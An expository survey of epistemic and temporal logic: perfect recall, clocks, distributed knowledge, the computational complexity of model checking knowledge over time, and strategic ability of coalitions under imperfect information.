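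Game theorists include a player's own actions in the definition of perfect recall. An extensive-form game is a tree of moves in which each player's decision points are grouped into information sets, and the player cannot tell apart the points within a set. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition, in which a player has perfect recall if, for any two points in the same information set, the player has passed through the same earlier information sets and taken the same actions there. This definition covers only the moments at which the player moves, whereas the definitions in epistemic logic cover every step. Timeability, the counterpart of synchrony, requires all points in an information set to lie at the same depth in the tree.

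Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, report that the game-theoretic definition is equivalent to three independent conditions:

- The player never forgets what they did.
- The player never forgets what they knew.
- Past, present and future are unambiguous for the player, which rules out not remembering whether one has already moved.

Perfect recall matters in game theory partly because of Kuhn's theorem. Under perfect recall, a player who randomises separately at each information set can do everything that is possible by randomising once over complete plans. This fails for a forgetful player, such as one who chooses left or right twice and forgets the first choice before making the second. The player can toss one coin before the game to pick "left both times" or "right both times", but two separate tosses would sometimes produce different choices. A team whose members have different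 information is equivalent to one forgetful player of this kind.

Schlegel and Sun question whether perfect recall is the right assumption for artificial agents, which may be able to commit to forgetting. A seller of information normally cannot let a buyer inspect it first, because the buyer would then have no reason to pay. If the buyer's agent runs on secure hardware that deletes the information unless the sale goes through, the seller can safely show it.

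### Knowledge and the next step

The characteristic law of synchronous perfect recall is that if an agent knows p will hold at the next step, then at the next step it will know that p holds. In symbols, this is KᵢX p → X Kᵢp, where X refers to the next step of a particular run (an infinite course of events).

To prove this, suppose that at time n of run r, agent i knows that p will hold next. Let r′ be any run that i cannot rule out at time n + 1. Since i has synchronous perfect recall, it has made the same observations on r and r′ at every step from 0 to n + 1, so it could not rule out r′ at time n either. Because i knew at time n that p would hold next, p holds at time n + 1 of r′. This applies to every run that i cannot rule out at time n + 1, so i knows p at that time.

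The law can fail for an agent that forgets. Let p be "the light was red at the start", and suppose the light is red now and about to go blank. A memoryless agent sees red, so it knows that p will hold next. When the light goes blank, the agent can no longer rule out that the light started green, so it does not know p. Adding a clock would not help, because the histories "red, blank" and "green, blank" have the same length.

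The law also fails for an agent that has perfect recall but no clock. Let p be "at least one step has passed", and suppose the light stays red for the first step. At the start, the agent knows that p will hold next, because p is true after any step. After the step, the agent still sees red and cannot rule out that no step has passed, so it doesn't know p. As Witzel remarks, the law implies that the mere ticking of the clock can affect an agent's mental state.

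A weaker law holds with or without a clock: if an agent knows that p will always hold, then it will always know p (KᵢG p → G Kᵢp). Halpern and colleagues report that an early draft of *Reasoning About Knowledge* conjectured that this law, added to the standard axioms for knowledge and time, was enough to derive every valid formula about agents with perfect recall. The conjecture was false. A complete system needs a stronger axiom:

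Kᵢφ₁ ∧ X(Kᵢφ₂ ∧ ¬Kᵢφ₃) → ¬Kᵢ¬(Kᵢφ₁ U (Kᵢφ₂ U ¬φ₃))

Suppose the agent knows that the light is red (φ₁). One step later, it knows that the light is blank (φ₂) but does not know that the light has only just gone blank (φ₃). There must be a history it cannot rule out in which the light has been blank for longer. Because the agent remembers seeing red, that history must include a red phase followed by a blank phase. Under the axiom, therefore, while the light is still red, the agent considers possible a course of events in which it knows "red" until it knows "blank", and continues to know "blank" until the light has been blank for more than a moment.

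Witzel gives an equivalent condition that refers only to single steps. Any history that the agent considers possible after an event must satisfy at least one of the following:

- The agent already considered it possible before the event.
- It extends by one step a history that the agent considered possible before the event.
- It extends by one step another history that the agent considers possible after the event.

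Under synchronous perfect recall, only the second case is needed, and the simple knowledge-and-next law is enough for a complete axiom system. Halpern and colleagues also show that giving agents a clock makes no further formulas of this language valid when nothing is assumed about what the agents remember or learn.

The converse law, X Kᵢp → KᵢX p, expresses *no learning*: if the agent will know p at the next step, it already knows that p will hold then. An agent does not learn if any two runs it cannot tell apart now will remain indistinguishable to it. With a clock, the converse law follows from this condition. Suppose i will know p at time n + 1. Any run that i cannot rule out at time n will still be possible for it at time n + 1, so p must hold in that run at time n + 1.

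Learning can break this law. Suppose a light is blank at first and then turns red or green. If it turns red, the agent will know at the next step that the light is red, but does not know beforehand that it will be. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea of no learning to work on blindfold games, in which a player follows a fixed plan without seeing what happens. No learning is a very strong assumption. If agents do not learn, have a clock and all start from the same known initial state, then at every moment they all know exactly the same things as one another.

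### Group memory with a clock

There are two natural ways to define a group's memory. One is to intersect the members' relations on histories, as the definition of distributed knowledge requires. The other is to imagine a joint observer who sees everything the members see at each step and remembers all of it.

With synchronous perfect recall, the two definitions agree. Take two histories of the same length. The intersection links them if, *for every member*, the member's observations match *at every step*. The joint observer cannot tell them apart if, *at every step*, the observations match *for every member*. These conditions differ only in the order of the two "every" clauses, so they are equivalent. (Histories of different lengths are never linked in either case.)

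A group of agents with synchronous perfect recall therefore behaves like one agent with synchronous perfect recall, and the knowledge-and-next law holds for it too: D_A X p → X D_A p. For the same reason, a coalition that acts on pooled observations can be analysed as a single player with perfect recall.

### Group memory without a clock

Without a clock, the two definitions are not equivalent. Suppose x and y both start at 0 and each changes to 1 once. Agent a watches x and agent b watches y.

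| | x changes first | y changes first |
|---|---|---|
| States (x, y) | (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) | (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) |
| a's memory with a clock | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| b's memory with a clock | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| a's memory without a clock | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| b's memory without a clock | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Joint observer's memory without a clock | (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) | (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) |

Without a clock, a and b each remember the same thing in both runs, so once both changes have happened, they have no distributed knowledge of the order. A joint observer, who watches events alongside them, does know the order, even without a clock. In this case, the imaginary agent that Halpern and Moses use to describe distributed knowledge knows only what someone could learn by reading the members' undated diaries afterwards.

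The joint observer can rule out every history that the group can, and sometimes more. If two histories look the same to the joint observer, they also look the same to each member, because a member's memory is one part of the joint observer's memory, with any repetitions created by separating out that part deleted.

The group can forget even though no member does. In the run where x changes first, consider the moment when a has seen x change but b has not yet seen y change. The two then have distributed knowledge that x changed first and that this will always remain true. They lose this knowledge after y changes. So even the weaker law for "always" fails for their distributed knowledge, although it holds for each agent separately. If a and b had exchanged information before y changed, each could have remembered the order.

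*On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge* (van der Meyden, 2008) discusses this gap in computer security. Two high-security agents, H1 and H2, each report to their own "downgrader", D1 or D2, which decides what to release to a low-security agent, L. In one example, L learns that H1 acted before H2. D1 and D2, L's only permitted sources, have no distributed knowledge of this order, because they would have made the same observations if H2 had acted first. An established definition of security nevertheless classifies the system as secure.

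Van der Meyden takes this as evidence against that definition of security and proposes stricter ones. But he also argues that intersection is not the only useful way to model combined information, and develops new operators similar to distributed knowledge. One reason is that a recipient may learn something from the order in which messages arrive. *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (Eggert, Schnoor and colleagues, 2013) explains that under one of the stricter definitions, L's observations may depend on what the downgraders have sent and on the order in which they and L acted. L may therefore know which downgrader acted first, even if the downgraders have no distributed knowledge of this.

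Control theorists encounter a similar problem when several sites monitor one system. Each site records the events it can see, including repeated ones, but not their order relative to events at other sites. Tripakis and Rudie (2021), in *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems*, discuss *joint observability*, which holds when the combined records are always enough to determine whether the system behaved correctly. In other words, the sites always have distributed knowledge of whether it did.

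In one of Tripakis and Rudie's examples, the events a and b alternate in correct behaviour, while faulty behaviour ends with extra b's. One site sees only a's and the other only b's. Neither can always recognise a fault alone, but comparing the two counts reveals it. Earlier work showed that joint observability is undecidable, even for finite-state systems. Tripakis and Rudie prove that a stronger condition, under which at least one site can always tell whether there is a fault, is decidable. The two conditions coincide when there is a single observer, so the undecidability comes from combining separate records.

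One practical remedy is to synchronise occasionally. *Global and Local Error-Tolerant Decentralized State Estimation under Partially Ordered Observations* (2024) studies a coordinator that receives separate records from several sites and must consider the different orders in which the events may have occurred. A site might, for example, request synchronisation once it has observed two events since the last synchronisation. The coordinator is then uncertain only about the order of events that occur between one synchronisation and the next.

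Communication can also be asynchronous. *Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge* (Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois, 2026) modifies the logic of the operator R_A ("after the members of A have shared all their information") so that outsiders do not notice the exchange. Suppose Anne knows p, Bill knows "p implies q", and Cath is aware of this. Cath then knows that Anne would know q after sharing information with Bill. In the original logic, Cath notices when they share, so she then knows that Anne knows q. In the asynchronous version, they may share without Cath noticing, so she still considers it possible that Anne does not know q. The original axioms relating R_A to distributed knowledge therefore fail, for much the same reason that the knowledge-and-next law fails for an agent without a clock.

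## The cost of checking knowledge over time

A system with finitely many states can still have infinitely many histories, so an algorithm cannot determine what an agent with perfect recall knows by checking each history. The standard solution is the *subset construction*, which keeps only the part of the past that still matters. Reif first used it to eliminate imperfect information from two-player games, according to *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano, 2024).

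### The subset construction

An agent's information set S contains every state that the system could be in now, given everything the agent has seen so far. The construction replaces each state q with pairs (q, S), where q is the actual state and S is the information set of one agent. For an agent that has synchronous perfect recall and knows the initial state q₀, it works as follows:

1. Start with the pair (q₀, {q₀}).
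2. When the agent performs an action, list every state that the system can reach in one step from some state in S, given that action and any actions by the other agents.
3. Keep only the listed states that match the agent's new observation. They form the new information set.
4. At the pair (q, S), the agent knows p exactly when p is true in every state in S.

Dima and colleagues use this version of the update. If the system does not record actions, step 2 lists all successors of the states in S.

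The algorithm can discard the rest of the past because a history fits the agent's longer record exactly when its earlier part fits the earlier record and its last step fits the latest action and observation. The old set S already contains the last state of every history that fits the earlier record.

In the carriage example, suppose robot 1 knows that the carriage starts at position 0. The floor is dark only at position 1.

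| Robot 1's action | Colour it then sees | States reachable in one step | New information set |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | light | | {q0} |
| wait | light | q0, q2 | {q0, q2} |
| push | dark | q0, q1, q2 | {q1} |
| push | light | q1, q2 | {q2} |

At the end, robot 1 knows that the carriage is at position 2. Without memory, it would know only that the carriage is not at position 1.

The actual state always belongs to S, so a system with n states has at most n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs. There are n choices for q, and each of the other n − 1 states is either in S or not. Ten states give at most 5,120 pairs, and twenty give at most about 10.5 million. The actual number is often lower, because all states in S must look the same to the agent. For robot 1, the maximum is 12 pairs, but only five occur: q1 with {q1}, q0 with {q0} or {q0, q2}, and q2 with {q2} or {q0, q2}.

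The current pair alone determines whether the agent knows p at that moment. An ordinary model-checking algorithm for temporal logic can therefore treat the pairs as states and "the agent knows p" as one more proposition.

For an agent without a clock, Bozzelli and colleagues instead update the information set only when the agent's observation changes. The new set contains the successors that match the new observation, together with all states that the system can reach from them without the agent noticing another change.

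### Distributed knowledge as one more observer

If the members of a group A have synchronous perfect recall, their distributed knowledge is the knowledge of a joint observer who sees everything they see at each step. The algorithm can therefore add this observer to the system and track its information set S_A in the same way. D_A p holds exactly when p is true in every state in S_A. The limit of n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs still applies.

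The joint observer needs its own information set, because intersecting the members' sets can lose information. Suppose a penny and a quarter in a box both show heads. Agent a sees the penny and agent b sees the quarter. The box then closes, and from then on the state of the system records only whether the coins match. Agent a's information set now contains both "match" and "no match", because the quarter might have shown tails. Agent b's set also contains both, because the penny might have shown tails. The intersection therefore contains "no match", even though no single history fits what both agents saw and leads to that state. The joint observer saw both coins, so its information set contains only "match".

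A general translation for model checking with a clock adds one joint observer to the system for each group A that a formula mentions, and replaces D_A with that observer's individual knowledge. Results about individual knowledge then also apply to distributed knowledge, even when the papers that prove them do not mention it.

Without a clock, the translation fails because a joint observer can know more than the group. Joint observability, the undecidable problem about sites with separate records, can be written as a formula with D_A in a system where each site's observation changes whenever it sees an event. Model checking for distributed knowledge is therefore also undecidable when agents have perfect recall but no clock, so no other method works in every case.

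### Why nesting repeats the blow-up

An agent reasoning about another agent's knowledge sometimes needs more than a set of states. Two histories of the carriage can illustrate this. Both robots know that the carriage starts at position 0, and robot 2 feels a rough floor only at position 2.

In the first history, both robots push and the carriage stays where it is. Robot 2 feels a smooth floor, so it can tell that robot 1 also pushed. Robot 1 sees a light floor and draws the same conclusion about robot 2. Both information sets are {q0}, and robot 2 knows that robot 1 knows the position.

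In the second history, robot 2 pushes alone and then robot 1 pushes alone, so the carriage moves to position 2 and back. Robot 2 feels a rough floor and then a smooth one, and its information set is again {q0}. Robot 1 has seen only a light floor, so its information set is {q0, q2}. Robot 2 can work this out, so it knows that robot 1 does *not* know the position.

Both histories end with the same state and the same information set for robot 2, yet K₂K₁pos0 is true after the first and false after the second. To evaluate this formula, the algorithm has to record which pairs robot 2 considers possible, where each pair consists of a state and an information set for robot 1. The only such pair is (q0, {q0}) after the first history and (q0, {q0, q2}) after the second.

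The algorithm therefore builds the pairs for robot 1, treats them as the states of a new system, and repeats the construction for robot 2. If the first round produces N pairs, the second can produce N · 2ᴺ⁻¹. For a system with ten states, the maximum number of pairs rises from 5,120 after the first round to a number with 1,545 digits after the second. Each further switch between agents adds another exponential.

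Nested operators for the same agent do not have this effect. An agent's information set is the same in every history it cannot rule out, so it always knows what it knows and what it does not know. Bozzelli and colleagues therefore measure formulas by *alternation depth*, which counts consecutive nested operators for the same agent as one. For example, K₁¬K₁p has depth 1 and K₂K₁p has depth 2.

### Until, common knowledge and alternation

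The cost also depends on the temporal operators. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs with operators such as "next" and "until". Shilov and Garanina (2002), in *Combining Knowledge and Fixpoints*, summarise three results that van der Meyden and Shilov proved in 1999 for LTL with two agents and synchronous perfect recall:

- With common knowledge but without "until", model checking is PSPACE-complete.
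- With "until" and individual knowledge, it is decidable but nonelementary.
- With "until" and common knowledge, it is undecidable.

Removing "until" also removes "eventually" and "always", which leaves "next" as the only temporal operator. If a formula contains m "next" operators, its truth at the start depends only on the first m steps. The knowledge operators don't extend this limit, because agents with a clock can always tell histories of different lengths apart. If a formula contains "until", its truth can depend on steps arbitrarily far ahead.

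Common knowledge depends on chains of indistinguishable histories that can switch between agents any number of times. Each switch would need another round of the subset construction, so no fixed number of rounds is enough. Because the problem is undecidable, no other algorithm can solve it either. Shilov and Garanina find the same pattern in branching time, where model checking for a version of CTL with actions is nonelementary with individual knowledge and undecidable with common knowledge.

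A logic can also express common knowledge without an operator for it. Bozianu and colleagues study a language with fixpoints, which define a set of histories by a condition that refers to the set itself. In this language, φ is common knowledge between a and b in the largest set of histories where φ is true and both agents know that the current history belongs to the set. Model checking for the full language is therefore undecidable. It becomes decidable if such a condition can involve the knowledge of two agents only when one of them observes everything the other does.

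For individual knowledge, Bozzelli and colleagues determined the exact complexity of model checking at each alternation depth, a question that had been open for 20 years. For formulas of depth at most k, where k is at least 1, the problem is (k − 1)-EXPSPACE-complete. The class m-EXPSPACE contains the problems solvable with memory bounded by a tower of m exponentials, and 0-EXPSPACE is PSPACE. Depth 1 thus requires polynomial memory, depth 2 exponential and depth 3 doubly exponential. The theorem covers LTL, CTL and CTL\* (which combines the two), and it holds with or without a clock. With a clock, it extends to distributed knowledge if each group counts as a separate agent when measuring depth.

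The algorithm behind the upper bound removes one level of alternation at a time. It builds a system whose states include every agent's information set, evaluates the innermost knowledge formulas in that system, and labels each state with new propositions that record the results. It then replaces those formulas with the propositions. Each time the algorithm removes a level, the system grows exponentially.

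The last level needs less memory because the algorithm doesn't have to store the whole system. A single information set takes one bit per state, so the algorithm can follow one path at a time and keep only the current state and information sets. If any path satisfies the temporal part of the formula, so does some path that eventually repeats a loop, and both the loop and the part before it have at most exponential length, so a counter for the steps needs only polynomially many digits.

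Bozzelli and colleagues prove the lower bound by encoding a tiling puzzle, in which a grid must be filled with coloured tiles so that adjacent edges match. The length of each row is a tower of exponentials. The encoding uses only two agents, and the formula for each depth is fixed, so the difficulty comes from the size of the system, not the length of the formula.

In practice, formulas tend to be short and systems large, so it matters how checking time grows with the size of the system. Engelhardt, Gammie and van der Meyden, in *Model Checking Knowledge and Linear Time*, point out that this growth is only linear for any fixed LTL formula without knowledge operators. They also show that, even with a single agent that has perfect recall, checking some fixed formula with knowledge operators is PSPACE-hard.

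Most of the extra computational complexity comes from agents' memory. Bozzelli and colleagues report that for memoryless agents, model checking remains P-complete for CTL and PSPACE-complete for LTL when individual and even common knowledge are added.

### Cheaper special cases

Some formulas need far fewer rounds of the construction than you would expect from their nesting. In *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*, Cohen and Lomuscio study formulas that combine individual knowledge with operators for the past, such as "once" and "yesterday". They call a formula *positive* if its only knowledge operator is "knows" and it negates only basic propositions. A *negative* formula is defined the same way, but with "considers possible" in place of "knows".

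Checking a positive formula takes time polynomial in the size of the system, however deeply the formula nests knowledge, although the exponent grows with the formula's length. This is because counterexamples have a simple form. For example, a counterexample to "b knows that a knows p" consists of the actual history, a second history that b cannot tell from it, and a third that a cannot tell from the second and in which p is false. The algorithm can follow the three histories in parallel, storing one state of each at a time, so it needs no information sets.

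Cohen and Lomuscio use the example of a channel that delivers a bit either immediately or after one step. Once the receiver has held the bit for n steps, "the receiver knows that the sender knows" can be repeated n times and still be true. The formula for this claim nests 2n knowledge operators. To check it, earlier algorithms built a system whose size was a tower of at least 2n exponentials. The new method takes time at most |S|⁶⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, where |S| is the number of states.

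A negative formula takes exponential time in the size of the system. A history is a counterexample to "b considers p possible" if p is false in every history that b confuses with it. To check this, the algorithm has to track all those histories together, which requires one subset construction. For formulas that mix the two kinds, the height of the tower of exponentials depends on how often "considers possible" alternates with negation. All these bounds extend to distributed knowledge, because the agents have a clock.

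Restricting the system can also make model checking easier. Engelhardt and colleagues show that model checking for LTL with synchronous perfect recall is in PSPACE if there is only one agent, or if agents communicate only by broadcasting to everyone at once. In broadcast systems, it stays in PSPACE even if the logic includes common knowledge.

Another restriction is no learning, as in a blindfold game. Bozzelli and colleagues prove that under this restriction, model checking with synchronous perfect recall falls to PSPACE, even with common knowledge. Their method does not work for agents without a clock, and they left open whether the problem with common knowledge is decidable for such agents.

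Measuring time in real numbers instead of steps makes the problem harder. *Positive and negative results on the decidability of the model-checking problem* (Dima, 2011) studies systems whose transitions depend on timers. If agents cannot see all the timers, model checking CTL with individual knowledge and perfect recall is undecidable, because the subset construction does not work in general for such systems. If every agent can see every timer, the construction has to track only the rest of the state, which is finite, so the problem is decidable.

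### Satisfiability

A formula is *valid* if it is true in every system, and it is satisfiable exactly when its negation is not valid. Halpern and colleagues summarise what Halpern and Vardi proved about validity in the late 1980s.

If nothing is assumed about memory, validity for LTL with individual knowledge is PSPACE-complete, and common knowledge raises this to EXPTIME. If agents have perfect recall, the costs are much higher:

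- With one agent, the problem takes doubly exponential time.
- With two or more agents and only individual knowledge, it is nonelementary. The time required is a tower of exponentials whose height is one more than the alternation depth.
- With two or more agents and common knowledge, it is undecidable. No algorithm can even list all the valid formulas, so there is no complete axiom system.

These results hold with or without a clock, and whether or not the system has a unique initial state.

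Halpern and Vardi's language does not include distributed knowledge. Their lower bounds still apply when one adds it, because D_{a} is the same as K_a, but using a joint observer does not extend their upper bounds to the larger language. In model checking, the given system determines what this observer sees, but in a satisfiability problem the translated formula allows systems in which the observer sees more than the members see together.

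Which cases are decidable also depends on how the models represent observations. Halpern and Vardi's agents can observe things that no proposition describes. Under *concrete observability*, each agent sees only the truth values of a fixed set of propositions. An agent with a clock therefore cannot distinguish two histories in which these values match at every step, though it might in Halpern and Vardi's models.

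This change makes satisfiability undecidable. Dima proves this in *Non-axiomatizability for Linear Temporal Logic of Knowledge with Concrete Observability* for LTL with individual knowledge and perfect recall, with or without a clock, even though the language has no common knowledge operator. The logic therefore has no complete axiom system. *Revisiting satisfiability and model-checking for CTLK with synchrony and perfect recall* (2008) had already proved that satisfiability is undecidable for CTL with individual knowledge and synchronous perfect recall. Both results still hold if distributed knowledge is added. Model checking remains decidable under concrete observability with a clock, because the subset construction works for any finite system in which each state determines what the agents observe.

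The table lists the main results for agents with perfect recall. "Knowledge" means individual knowledge, and the last column gives the effect of adding D_A to the language.

| Problem and language | Assumptions | Cost | With distributed knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking: LTL without "until", with common knowledge | clock | PSPACE-complete | same |
| Model checking: LTL, CTL or CTL\* with knowledge, alternation depth at most k | with or without clock | (k − 1)-EXPSPACE-complete | same with clock, undecidable without |
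| Model checking: LTL or CTL with common knowledge | with or without clock, two or more agents | undecidable | undecidable |
| Model checking: positive past-time formulas | clock | polynomial in system size | same |
| Model checking: negative past-time formulas | clock | exponential in system size | same |
| Satisfiability: LTL with knowledge | one agent | doubly exponential time | same |
| Satisfiability: LTL with knowledge | two or more agents, unrestricted observations | nonelementary | at least as hard |
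| Satisfiability: LTL with common knowledge | two or more agents, unrestricted observations | undecidable | undecidable |
| Satisfiability: LTL with knowledge | observations are fixed sets of propositions | undecidable | undecidable |

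## What a coalition can do on separate, pooled or common information

*Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time* (van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2003) introduced alternating-time temporal epistemic logic (ATEL), the first logic to combine knowledge with coalition operators. ATEL extends ATL with operators for individual knowledge, "everyone knows" and common knowledge. For example, Kₐφ → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F K_bφ means that if a knows φ, a can make sure that b eventually knows it. Model checking is complete for polynomial time, as it is for ATL.

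The computational complexity stays low because ATEL does not connect what agents know with what they can do. As in ATL, a strategy may depend on the actual state, even if the agent cannot observe it.

Jamroga and Ågotnes's *Constructive Knowledge* illustrates the problem with a robbery. A banker sets the code of a safe to 0 or 1, and a robber who cannot see the code then types a digit. The right digit opens the safe, and the wrong one locks the robber in the vault. In ATEL, the robber still has a strategy to open the safe, which is to type 0 if the code is 0 and 1 if the code is 1.

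Requiring the robber to know that he can open the safe, written K_r⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open, does not exclude this strategy. The formula requires a successful strategy in each state that he cannot rule out, but it does not have to be the same strategy in each. It is true here because he can type 0 in the first state and 1 in the second.

### Strategies an agent can follow

The usual remedy is to allow only *uniform* strategies. A strategy is uniform for agent *a* if it prescribes the same action after any two histories that *a* cannot tell apart. A joint strategy is uniform if each member's part is uniform for that member.

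In the carriage example, robot 1 can avoid position 1 by waiting at position 0 and pushing at position 2, but this strategy is not uniform because robot 1's colour sensor cannot distinguish the two positions. No uniform strategy works, since pushing is unsafe at position 0 and waiting is unsafe at position 2. Memory does not help, even if robot 1 knows that the carriage starts at position 0. If it pushes, robot 2 can wait, and the carriage moves to position 1. If it waits, it can no longer tell whether the carriage is at position 0 or position 2, so neither action is safe at the next step.

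However, having a uniform strategy that works is not enough if the agent doesn't know which one it is. In another version of the robbery, the banker has set the code to 23087 and left, and the robber is standing in front of the safe. "Type 23087, whatever you see" is a uniform strategy, and it works. The robber knows that some strategy of this kind works, because the safe must have a code, but he doesn't know which one.

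Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguishes four meanings of "A can achieve φ", from weakest to strongest:

1. There is a rule for choosing actions that achieves φ, whether or not A could follow it.
2. There is a uniform strategy that achieves φ from the actual situation. This is *objective ability*.
3. A knows that there is such a strategy. In every situation A cannot rule out, some uniform strategy works.
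4. A knows of a particular strategy that it works. One uniform strategy works in every situation A cannot rule out.

The robber at lunchtime has the first three kinds of ability but not the fourth. Philosophers call the knowledge involved in the third kind *de dicto* and that in the fourth *de re*. Jamroga compares the distinction to Gilbert Ryle's contrast between "knowing that" and "knowing how". Formally, the third and fourth kinds differ only in the order of "for every situation" and "there is a strategy".

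Objective ability is still useful, for example to an engineer who sees the whole system and wants to know whether some program would make a machine succeed, even if the machine could not have chosen that program itself. The fourth meaning is the relevant one for an agent that has to choose its own strategy, and most logics of ability under imperfect information use it.

To express both kinds of knowledge, Jamroga and Ågotnes evaluate formulas in sets of states instead of single states, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true in a set Q if one uniform strategy of A achieves φ from every state in Q. An ordinary knowledge operator checks separately each state that the agent cannot rule out. Their new operator, *constructive knowledge*, collects these states into one set and requires a single strategy that works from all of them. At lunchtime, the robber knows in the ordinary sense that he can open the safe, but does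 not know it constructively.

An agent can constructively know something false. No single strategy opens the safe whatever the code is, so the robber constructively knows that he cannot open it. But in the actual state, he could open it by typing 23087. Jamroga and Ågotnes show that a simple restriction on the formulas that follow the constructive knowledge operator rules out such cases.

### Three semantics for coalitions

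Saying that a coalition knows which strategy works is ambiguous, because there are several kinds of group knowledge. Jamroga and Ågotnes imagine a gang of robbers. If the robbers can discuss their plans beforehand, they can combine what they know to find the best strategy, which suggests distributed knowledge. If they have to coordinate without communicating, each must identify the same strategy, know that the others have identified it, know that they know this, and so on, which suggests common knowledge. A company might hire consultants to find a strategy that its own staff can carry out, in which case only the consultants need to know that it works.

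A semantics for coalitions has to specify what information each member's actions can depend on and from which states the joint strategy must succeed. The table shows three combinations of these choices for agents with perfect recall.

| Semantics | A member's actions may depend on | The joint strategy must work from |
|---|---|---|
| Separate information (ATL_iR) | what that member has observed | every history that at least one member cannot rule out |
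| Pooled information (ATL_iR^D) | what all members together have observed | every history that no member can rule out |
| Common knowledge | what that member has observed | every history that a chain of members' indistinguishability relations can reach |

The three semantics are the same for a single agent, but for larger coalitions they correspond to three kinds of group knowledge. "φ until φ" is true exactly when φ is true now, so the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U φ) means that φ is true in every history from which the strategy must work. Under separate information, this means that everyone in A knows φ. Under pooled information, it means that φ is distributed knowledge in A, and under the common-knowledge semantics, that φ is common knowledge in A.

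Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici, in *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*, also consider coalitions whose members pool their knowledge when choosing a strategy but then act on their own observations. An example is a group of robbers who meet before the robbery but cannot talk during it.

*A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (Belardinelli, Dima and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that shows how the three semantics in the table differ. It is 3 p.m. Greenwich Mean Time, and two agents want to meet. Agent 1 can go to the meeting place now or wait an hour. Agent 2 can go at 3 p.m. or 4 p.m. local time. Agent 1 does not know whether they are in Paris or London, so it cannot tell the first two situations below apart. Agent 2 does not know whether it is winter or summer, so it cannot tell the last two apart. The last three columns show whether the agents have a joint strategy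 to meet.

| Situation | Local time | Choices that lead to a meeting | Pooled | Separate | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, winter | 4 p.m. | 1 goes now, 2 goes at 4 | yes | yes | no |
| London, winter | 3 p.m. | 1 goes now, 2 goes at 3; or 1 waits, 2 goes at 4 | yes | no | no |
| London, summer | 4 p.m. | 1 goes now, 2 goes at 4 | yes | yes | no |

If the agents pool their information, they always know which situation they are in and can choose accordingly.

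Now suppose they keep their information separate and are in Paris in winter. Agent 1 cannot rule out London in winter, so their strategy must work in both places. One such strategy is for agent 1 to go now and for agent 2, who can tell the two situations apart, to go at 4 in Paris and at 3 in London. But in London in winter, agent 2 could not rule out summer, when going at 3 would mean missing agent 1. Agent 1 therefore has little reason to expect agent 2 to follow this strategy there. As Belardinelli and colleagues point out, both agents know that the strategy works, but neither can rely on the other to choose it.

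In London in winter, a strategy must work in all three situations, because each of the other two is possible as far as one of the agents knows. Agent 1 has to go now for the strategy to work in Paris, and agent 2 has to go at 4 for it to work in the summer. These choices fail in London in winter, so no strategy works in all three situations. Under the common-knowledge semantics, a strategy must work in all three whichever one the agents are in, because a chain of such possibilities connects them. The agents therefore never have a strategy that works.

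The stricter requirement lets the members coordinate without further communication. Jamroga describes a method in which they agree on a ranking of all joint strategies before the game. Whenever they need to choose, each member lists the strategies that work from every history in the chain and picks the highest-ranked one. All members obtain the same list, so they pick the same strategy.

If the goal contains no coalition or knowledge operators, a coalition that can achieve it under the common-knowledge semantics can also achieve it on separate information, because the same strategy has to work from fewer histories. A coalition that can achieve it on separate information can also achieve it on pooled information, because the members can ignore the extra information.

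### Shopping and the nursery run

In the meeting example, the agents disagree about where they are when they choose a strategy. Pooling can also matter when everyone knows the initial state, because the members may learn different things later. Dima and colleagues give the example of Alice and Bob, a married couple who work for the same company. When they arrive at work, each gets a short or a long task, but they never both get the long one. After work, one of them does the shopping and the other fetches their child from the nursery. The supermarket closes early, so whoever has the long task cannot do the shopping.

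Suppose Alice and Bob agree on a plan in the morning but cannot communicate during the day. If Alice has the short task, she cannot rule out that Bob has the long one. If he does, only she can do the shopping, so under any successful plan she must go to the supermarket whenever she has the short task. The same is true of Bob. If both have the short task, they therefore both go shopping and leave the child at the nursery.

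| Alice's task | Bob's task | What separate plans require | A plan based on pooled information |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | long | Alice shops | Alice shops, Bob fetches the child |
| long | short | Bob shops | Bob shops, Alice fetches the child |
| short | short | both shop | Bob shops, Alice fetches the child |

The formula for their goal is ⟨⟨Alice, Bob⟩⟩(valid U (c ∧ s)), where c means that someone has fetched the child, s means that someone has done the shopping, and "valid" is true as long as neither has made a disallowed move. The formula is true under pooled information and false under separate information. Alice and Bob also need memory, because once the time for a short task has passed, they must work out from their earlier observations whether they have finished.

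In ATL_iR^D, a coalition's strategy maps each sequence of joint observations to one action per member. Dima and colleagues interpret this as a *virtual supervisor* to whom the members report their observations, and who tells each of them what to do and nothing else. The supervisor exists only as long as the coalition does.

The supervisor is introduced to meet an objection. If Alice and Bob really told each other about their tasks, each would know more afterwards and might be able to achieve more later, alone or in another coalition. In ATL_iR^D, acting together has no such effect, because each agent's knowledge always depends only on its own observations and actions.

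This separation is somewhat artificial. Suppose Alice has the short task and the supervisor sends her to the nursery. If she knows the plan in the table, she can infer that Bob also has the short task, because otherwise she would be shopping. In the logic she does not learn this, because she considers every run that matches her own observations and actions, including runs in which the supervisor follows a different plan. The interpretation therefore fits members who carry out instructions without knowing the supervisor's plan.

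Bulling and colleagues raise the different concern that pooling arguably turns a coalition into what is in effect a single agent. Jamroga supports this by translating models and formulas of the pooled semantics into ones that mention only single-agent coalitions. ATL_iR^D is therefore a natural description of a central controller with several sensors, but a poor one of a team that cannot communicate while it acts. Treating the coalition as a single agent also makes model checking decidable for ATL_iR^D, whereas it is undecidable for ATL_iR.

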